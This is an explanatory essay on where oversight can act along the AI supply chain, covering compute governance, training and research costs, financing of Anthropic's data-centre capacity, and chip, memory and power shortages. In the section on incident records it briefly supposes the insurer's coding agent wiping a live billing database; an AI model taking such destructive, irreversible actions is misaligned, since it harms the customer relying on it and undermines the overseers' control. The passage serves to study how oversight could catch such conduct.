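# Bottlenecks in building and running advanced AI systems, and where oversight can take hold

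## How an AI system is built and run, and what makes a control point

Advanced AI systems come out of a long supply chain. Semiconductor firms make specialised chips, data-centre owners install thousands of them, a few developers use them to train large models, and a much wider set of companies and individuals turn those models into working products. People working on AI governance, the effort to steer the technology through law, contracts and norms, have to decide where along this chain someone should monitor activity, attach conditions to it or refuse to allow it. A popular proposal is to do this near the start, at the chip makers, the cloud companies and the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date). The proposal is appealing because training such a model takes rare hardware and a great deal of money, while the software that puts a finished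 model to work can be short and free.

### From a coding agent back to the chip

Suppose an insurance company wants to modernise an old billing program and gives the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools. The insurer's engineers describe the goal in ordinary English and allow the agent to read files, edit them and run tests. This is deployment, the last stage in the chain, where the insurer decides whether the agent may work with live customer records or only a copy.

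The model inside Claude Code cannot do anything on the insurer's computers by itself, since it only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, carries out the actions. The scaffold sends the model the task, the relevant files and a list of tools. The model replies with, say, a request to run the billing tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the results to what it has already sent and received, and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or a person stops it. A basic scaffold contains little more than this loop, and a competent programmer can write one.

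Each turn of the loop requires a reply from the model, which the insurer does not have. The insurer's scaffold uses an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over a network, to send requests to servers that Anthropic controls. Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Because every request passes through these servers, Anthropic can record or limit requests, or close the account.

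The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on those servers. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a large network of simple processing units, and anyone who has the file of weights can copy and run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. If the insurer had chosen one of these open-weight models, it could have run the agent on its own machines without going through a supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts wrote for policymakers, warns that a developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it and that users can more easily remove its safeguards.

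A training run produces a model's weights in two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, using more human labour and less compute. Compute means both the computing power used for AI and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since January 2025, a growing share of gains in ability has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and a smaller share from pre-training.

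The chips sit in data centres, and the developer need not own either. Park, in the trade outlet Forkast, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies whose chips or facilities Anthropic uses. According to capefearadvisors' summary of SpaceX's prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity in two clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Anthropic has many such contracts, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so the insurer could switch to another model next month while Anthropic went on paying for its data centres.

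Far fewer companies supply the chips than run the data centres. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for designing AI chips at 80–95%. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of advanced chips. The leading factories print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Mapping AI Policy* adds three groups that the insurer's story leaves out or barely touches: suppliers of training data, platforms that support or distribute AI products, and end users. It also warns against equating a link in the chain with a company. Google rents out computing power, holds data through YouTube, trains models and sells the Gemini application, so a rule for "cloud providers" and a rule for "model developers" would both apply to it.

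### Bottlenecks and control points

A bottleneck, in the strict sense, is the input whose shortage limits how fast people can build or use AI. People who discuss this chain often also use the word for a control point, which is a place where some party can observe an activity, set conditions on it or refuse it.

In the insurer's project, the few engineers who still understand the old billing code are a bottleneck, because the agent's work piles up until one of them has time to check it. No regulator could oversee AI through them, since they work for many employers and nobody can measure what they know. The account credential that lets the scaffold reach Anthropic's model is a control point, because Anthropic can revoke it and stop the agent in the middle of its task. Anthropic can issue another credential at almost no cost, so a shortage of them never delays anyone.

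Advanced chips are currently both a bottleneck and a control point, which is probably why the two ideas are easily confused. But an input can be one without being the other. If factories doubled their output, chips might no longer limit progress, even though the same few manufacturers could still turn customers away. Chips could also stay scarce while production spread to so many firms and countries that a buyer refused by one supplier could go to another.

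In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish two ways states use the hubs of global networks against one another. Under the "panopticon effect" a state gathers information from a hub, and under the "chokepoint effect" it cuts others off. The United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, as long as they agree. In internet communications, the United States can oblige the hub companies to hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that they exclude another country.

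The AI chain has similar gaps. SpaceX can withdraw its capacity from Anthropic with three months' notice, but that right doesn't let it see what Anthropic is training. An analyst with satellite pictures can see a new data centre go up but can't switch anything off. Cloud companies come closer to being able to both see and stop what customers do. They already measure chip hours and energy because they bill by usage, and they can cut off a customer at once, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank's ability to freeze an account. But these measurements show how much computing a customer did and reveal little about its purpose.

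Governments seldom hold any of these levers. In *Control point analysis*, a paper on the internet, Clark (2012) argued that laws, procurement and research funding shape the network indirectly, by influencing the actors who control it. He therefore asked who can exercise direct control, what options they have, and how others can influence them. For chips, the answer to the third question depends partly on where companies are based. ASML is subject to Dutch law and TSMC to Taiwanese law, so the US government needs to win its partners' cooperation or put some pressure on them, whereas the largest cloud companies have their headquarters in the United States.

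### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, makes the fullest case for acting on hardware. Its two halves match the distinction above. The first argues that compute matters a great deal for frontier models, and the second that four properties of compute make it possible for authorities to govern it.

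The first property that makes something a control point is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs permits and a power connection. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. The greater difficulty is that most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so finding one does not show whether anyone is training a model in it.

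Excludability means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use chips must own or rent them, and a chip running one customer's calculations cannot run another's at the same time. Information is harder to withhold, because a downloaded research paper can spread at no cost even after its publisher takes down the original. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

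Chips are quantifiable because inspectors can count them, and each type has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. Inspectors can use these figures to estimate how large a training run a cluster could complete, and lawmakers can set numerical limits.

The last property is supply chain concentration, the dominance of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML described above. It makes the other three usable because a regulator can follow the sales of a few firms but not thousands. New competitors also arrive slowly. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

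The paper rates the other ingredients of AI on the same scale, along with the finished model.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled staff | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

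These ratings are judgements unsupported by measurement, and some are open to dispute. Data gets a "low" for concentration because many people and websites produce it, but Curl and Rozenshtein find the businesses that broker and label data fairly concentrated. The general pattern is easier to accept. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. Staff are hard to compare (a researcher's citation count is a poor guide to what they will build next), and privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a state may steer them.

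The trained model's column has a "high" because few organisations can produce a frontier model. On the other three properties, the model looks more like data than like a chip. Proposals to oversee "the model and its hardware" therefore combine two rather different things. A regulator can easily find the developer, but finding every copy of the weights after a leak or a public release is much harder.

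### The central argument

The case for placing oversight early in the chain can now be set out in full:

1. Capable models need scarce inputs.
2. Turning a model into an agent needs little.
3. Oversight works best where there are few parties to oversee.
4. Therefore oversight should apply to the model and its hardware.

Support for premise 1 depends on what "capable" means. If it means "at the frontier", the premise gains support if the best models keep requiring more compute than all but a few organisations can obtain. Sastry and colleagues report that training compute for notable systems doubled about every six months after 2010, far faster than chips became cheaper, and that in 2024 even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. If "capable" means "able to do serious harm", this trend is much weaker evidence, because models at a fixed level of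 danger can become possible on smaller budgets even as frontier models require more compute. Evidence against the premise in this second sense would include algorithms that reach a given ability with less compute, and cheap copying through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples, and judges that training spread over several sites has already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. It also notes that distillation needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself.

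The best test of premise 2 is to hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold. The premise stands if a bare loop does nearly as well as an elaborate commercial product, and weakens if agents become useful or dangerous only after months of engineering. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a company with thousands of busy agents needs far more. If serious uses turn out to require computing on that scale, premise 2 would be partly false, but the conclusion would be stronger, because large deployments would show up in the same data centres as training runs.

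Premise 3 is a claim about institutions, so the evidence for or against it comes from how actual controls have worked. Financial messaging supports it. The premise would be weaker if the few parties could resist their overseers, or if controls became less effective with use. Curl and Rozenshtein raise the second possibility for both chips and cloud services, because restrictions give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry and give developers a reason to find methods that need less hardware. They report disagreement over how far this has happened in China. Signs that controls are weakening would include more and better chips from outside the controlled supply chain, and customers moving to providers in countries with lighter rules.

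Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a party near the start of the chain can learn enough there to prevent the harm at the end. Sastry and colleagues defend a version of this claim. They argue that deployments are hard to find, since a thief or a downloader can run a model on modest equipment, and that a single use can have effects far out of proportion to its size, as when a model helps to design a pathogen. They conclude that rules for deployment would not suffice without rules for development, and they expect both. On the other side, Curl and Rozenshtein cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output is harmful depends on its context. A restriction on chips, for instance, slows medical research as much as weapons work.

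Incident records could help decide between these positions. If the insurer's agent wiped the billing database, investigators would want to know whether tests at Anthropic could have revealed the tendency beforehand, or whether the insurer caused the loss by giving the agent access to live records. Many cases of the first kind would support the conclusion, and many of the second would count against it.

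## What it costs to train a frontier model, and who can pay

The case for early oversight starts from the premise that capable models need scarce inputs. Money is an obvious candidate, and a short formula gives the price of a single training run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600 gives the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total operations in the training run by that number gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

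A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 80 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the run in 33 days. The run would cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $240 million at $3.

That utilisation is optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the same formula with utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. At 15%, the run in the example needs 187 million chip-hours and costs about $375 million at $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, because the model has to generate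 its attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The cost per FLOP therefore rises as developers shift training towards reinforcement learning.

The formula also gives the cost of renting a cluster, which someone must first buy. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and electricity. For the smaller figure, they assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, and counted only the hardware value lost during the run. The $40 million is the better measure of what the model cost, but someone still needed the capital to buy the $800 million of hardware.

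The smaller measure of cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Cottier and colleagues checked this against cloud rental prices, which gave costs that were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate. They projected from data ending in 2023, before the present boom, that the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

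### Research costs more than the final run

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu then found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6% of $141 million) and Z.ai (12.3% of $216 million).

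Both Chinese companies published their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but neither said how much went to final training runs. Denain and Wu therefore listed the models each company had released, using a period one quarter later than the spending period because a company pays for compute some months before a release. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it when the developer had disclosed too little, and converted the total to dollars with the formula above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and the missing FLOP counts to see how much the result changed.

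The estimated share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Hailuo 02, a video model, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and it makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's true share may also be lower than estimated, because its figure for research compute omits hardware that the company owns. The individual percentages therefore deserve little weight, but only a very large error would make final runs the majority of spending at any of the three companies.

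At these shares, a developer whose final runs cost $200 million would spend between $0.9 billion and $2.1 billion on research compute. That money pays for experiments that inform several models, so it isn't the cost of any single one. Developers need these experiments largely because they don't know in advance which ideas will work. A company that follows the leaders can avoid some of this spending by reading their papers or training on their models' outputs. If so, followers should put a larger share of their budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

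Staff are the other large cost that the formula leaves out. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models, while energy made up only 2–6%. But they assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run. Denain and Wu's percentages imply a multiple of 4 to 10 for the whole research programme, which suggests that the older study underestimated the share of costs that went to experiments and overestimated the share that went to staff.

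More recent accounts still show staff as a substantial expense, but smaller than compute. Epoch AI pieced together Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Compute for research and inference made up about 70% of the total, compared with 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai.

### The bill at the frontier in 2026

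Anthropic now spends more on compute in a quarter than it spent on everything in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The first two quarters together came to $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These sums include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

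Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to compute bought at short notice at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put this short-term compute at $5.0 billion, about half the quarter's compute bill.

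The companies that supply Anthropic face even larger costs, and face them earlier. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The $38 billion estimate is for a hypothetical American facility filled with one type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses a different model and gives $44 billion. When Epoch AI spread the $38 billion over the life of the equipment and added running costs, the data centre cost $7 billion a year if the servers lasted seven years and $13 billion if they lasted three.

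Lack of capital is a real barrier to training frontier models, but a much lower one for models behind the frontier. Only a few companies can take on the financial commitments that frontier training requires. But MiniMax built its models in Denain and Wu's sample while spending a total of $314 million across the whole company in the first nine months of 2025, which many companies and most governments could afford.

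### How investors paid for $34.5 billion of chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic got most of the money from others. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of systems built around TPUs, the AI chips Google develops with Broadcom.

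Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years, which gave investors a predictable series of payments to lend against. AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this transaction (a "special purpose vehicle"), borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and rents them to Anthropic. Because the company has no other assets or debts, lenders can see exactly which payments and equipment back their loan.

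Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, along with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan.

The lenders do not all bear the same risk. The debt comes in three layers, or tranches:

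| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the proceeds do not cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get the $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

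Broadcom takes this risk because it profits when customers install more TPUs. It also has a longer record of steady earnings than Anthropic. The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B roughly measures the value of Broadcom's promise. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year, because the gap also reflects that A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders.

The buildings are financed in the same way. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion against rent from Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the finished space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack fails to pay, Google covers part of the loss. Investors appear ready to fund more deals like the first. Park reports a preliminary follow-on deal of $36 billion for more TPUs, and Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

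Anthropic can also sell shares. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and had $131 billion of that left. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before fees.

### Whether money will run short

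Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, which is good evidence for this conclusion. Rental prices also support it. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but it should have fallen if chips were plentiful and developers lacked the money to rent them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

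The deal, however, is better evidence of investors' faith in Broadcom than in AI developers, because Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt. The buildout can continue this way only while a few strong companies are willing and able to guarantee its debt, and those companies are themselves under strain.

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. By late October the spending boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, with more money going out than their businesses brought in, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). A company in that position can still expand, but only by drawing down savings, borrowing or selling shares.

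The Bank of England warned about the way the industry fills this gap, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). It noted that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year, and worried that stress in one part of the system would spread to others.

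The Broadcom guarantee shows how that could happen. If Anthropic defaulted, the most likely cause would be a fall in demand for AI. The same fall would lower the resale value of the racks, which would increase what Broadcom owes, and would cut Broadcom's own chip sales just when it had to pay. Lenders would not have two independent sources of repayment, because both depend on the same forecast of AI demand.

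Anthropic's finances show why the problem is not immediate. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its spending commitments total $895.4 billion, more than analysts calculated from its first prospectus. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, judges that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute spending. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of the commitments as either conditional on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or open to termination. All but $4.3 billion of that amount falls after September 2027. A credit squeeze could therefore remove a large part of Anthropic's planned capacity without affecting the capacity it uses today.

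The views of Epoch AI and the Bank of England are therefore compatible. At the end of 2026, frontier developers are mostly short of chips and the memory and power to run them, and money does not appear to be holding back training. But money could become the bottleneck within months if investors came to expect lower profits.

### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

Developers can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

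| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by then, but owners need time to install them. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is 38% in the first case and about half in the second. These figures leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips could raise each of these two developers'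 totals by around a quarter.

The rest of the world's chips recommend videos, generate images, run open-weight models and train those of smaller developers. On the one-quarter assumption, these chips amount to nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of them could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the start of this section in about five weeks. A regulator who watched only the five leading developers would miss that run. Watching the chips' owners would give the regulator a better chance of detecting it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute.

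The leading companies have been increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. Their share would then rise by a third each year, passing 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* more recently estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in the total stock slowed to that rate and the two companies kept growing fourfold, they would reach 80% in about three years.

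Once the headroom is gone, the leaders can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, so three doublings would take it to nearly 8% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

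The alternative is that compute grows more slowly, which would not stop progress. Even if spending stayed level, developers would add chips every year, each generation of chips would improve on the last, and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had. The effect on oversight is uncertain. Two companies with most of the world's compute would be easier to oversee than a scattered industry, but slower growth at the top would give other developers time to catch up.

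### Lenders and guarantors as overseers

Developers rely heavily on other people's money, but the people who provide it have less power to set conditions than the sums suggest. Anthropic's reserves at the end of September were four times the size of the chip loan, so if Apollo had refused, Anthropic could still have obtained the racks at a higher cost. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds also compete to make such loans. Lenders would have much more power over a young company without reserves, so their influence is weakest over the developers with the strongest models.

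Guarantors are scarcer, and so far the main ones are Broadcom and Google, which have the necessary credit and an interest in selling chips, although Park describes a smaller deal in which J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit. But a government that wanted Broadcom or Google to refuse a developer could ask them to withhold the chips, without involving the loan. Google would also have mixed motives as an overseer, since it supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders.

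Contracts can tie compute to a developer's conduct. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic's access to additional capacity depended on its continued commercial performance, according to the news story *Anthropic announces deal with Google Broadcom says revenue has tripled*. A lender could in principle add a safety condition, such as an outside evaluation of Anthropic's latest model before each of the sixteen payments. But the terms that Epoch AI describes are all commercial, and lenders have a reason to keep them that way. They get their money back only if Anthropic keeps earning, so a condition that stopped it from releasing a model would put their repayment at risk. A default would not take the chips out of use either, because Broadcom would want a new tenant or buyer as soon as possible.

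Investors who buy Anthropic's new shares will have even less say in how the company is run. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special class of share, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

Finance is more useful as a source of information. Denain and Wu could estimate research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai only because stock exchange rules had forced both companies to publish accounts, and Anthropic's prospectus revealed its compute bill and commitments. Such figures arrive weeks or months late and combine training with inference, so they cannot show that a particular training run is under way. A regulator could still use them to decide which companies to examine more closely, and to check whether a developer's reports about its training are plausible given its spending.

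## Chips, memory and electricity: which input is short

A lender can agree within months to finance a gigawatt of AI equipment, but the factories that make the chips take years to build. Each chip needs parts from several of these factories, so a shortage of one part delays the whole order. Since 2023, the scarcest input has shifted among packaging, electricity, silicon and memory.

### From the design to the server

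Five companies design most AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia accounted for about half the chips they had shipped by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A higher estimate of Nvidia's share, 80–95%, probably covers only chips for sale. Google traditionally rented out its chips through its cloud service instead of selling them, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. Most designers own no chip factories, so they cannot relieve a shortage themselves.

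A manufacturer prints the designer's circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It needs one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Memory makers buy these machines too, so an AI chip's processor and memory both depend on the same supplier.

TSMC then cuts each finished wafer into logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the calculations. It makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, and Samsung and Intel are its only rivals. Building a new factory takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Much of that time goes into building the clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

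High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. A gigabyte of it uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and new memory factories take years to build. Memory now accounts for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost.

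TSMC joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's process, CoWoS. TSMC expanded packaging much faster than wafer production. According to Epoch AI, packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell assemble the packaged chips into servers, along with ordinary processors, networking chips and more DRAM. Assembly is quick, but the extra parts compete with AI chips for wafers and memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that Nvidia's newest server racks carry 1,536 gigabytes of DRAM for each ordinary processor, three times as much as the previous generation. CNAS expects ordinary processors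 to run short as well, because AI agents use them for tasks such as web browsing.

The last step is to install the chips in a building with enough electricity. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts.

### Why the tightest point moves

CNAS identifies packaging as the binding constraint in 2023, power for data centres as the most common one in 2024 and 2025, and the production of logic wafers and memory as the tightest in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage later, to late 2024 and early 2025, with memory replacing it as the main constraint during 2025. The two accounts differ partly because Epoch AI covers only the chip's components, not electricity.

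Which input is short also depends on the company. A developer may have a finished building but no chips, or chips on order but no grid connection. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their problem had shifted from power to chips.

The shortage moves from one input to another mostly because some kinds of capacity take longer to build than others. When demand for AI jumps, it rises at every step at once, and the step with the least spare capacity runs short first. Suppliers at that step invest, and if they can expand quickly, the shortage moves to a slower step. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years and could then package more chips than the wafer and memory factories could supply parts for, because those factories could not catch up in the same time.

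Expecting a shortage of one input can also cause a shortage of another. If a cloud company expects to lack electricity, it orders fewer chips, and chip makers see less reason to build factories, so chips are short when the electricity arrives. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC makes a similar calculation about packaging, because extra packaging lines are useless without wafers to package.

The manufacturers had reasons to be slow to expand. Early in the pandemic, car and electronics companies cancelled their chip orders, and when demand recovered they found that suppliers had given their production slots to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Customers began ordering the same chips twice to be sure of getting some. Manufacturers expanded to meet these inflated orders and ended up with idle factories and heavy losses.

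Memory makers have repeatedly overbuilt. When demand rises, prices soar, every producer builds factories, and the new factories open at the same time, creating a glut. CNAS says these cycles reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three today. Those three were losing money on memory in 2023, just as the AI boom began, and cut their investment.

TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. TSMC also reserved capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

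This caution looks excessive now, but it was reasonable at the time. A factory that opens in 2026 was decided on between about 2022 and 2024, when few people would have planned for a customer like Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. By November 2025, Wei put demand for TSMC's advanced capacity at about three times what it could produce. The company was delaying maintenance to produce more wafers and had reportedly turned down requests for additional supply from Nvidia and Broadcom.

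### Who can outbid whom

A buyer can get more of a scarce input by waiting for new factories or by taking supply from other buyers. Taking supply is much quicker, but it only works while other buyers have some to give up.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Makers of phones, computers and networking equipment took most of the other wafers. If the four AI designers doubled their wafer purchases while production stayed the same, other buyers' supply would fall by about 14%. AI designers can usually pay enough to get those extra wafers, because their chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

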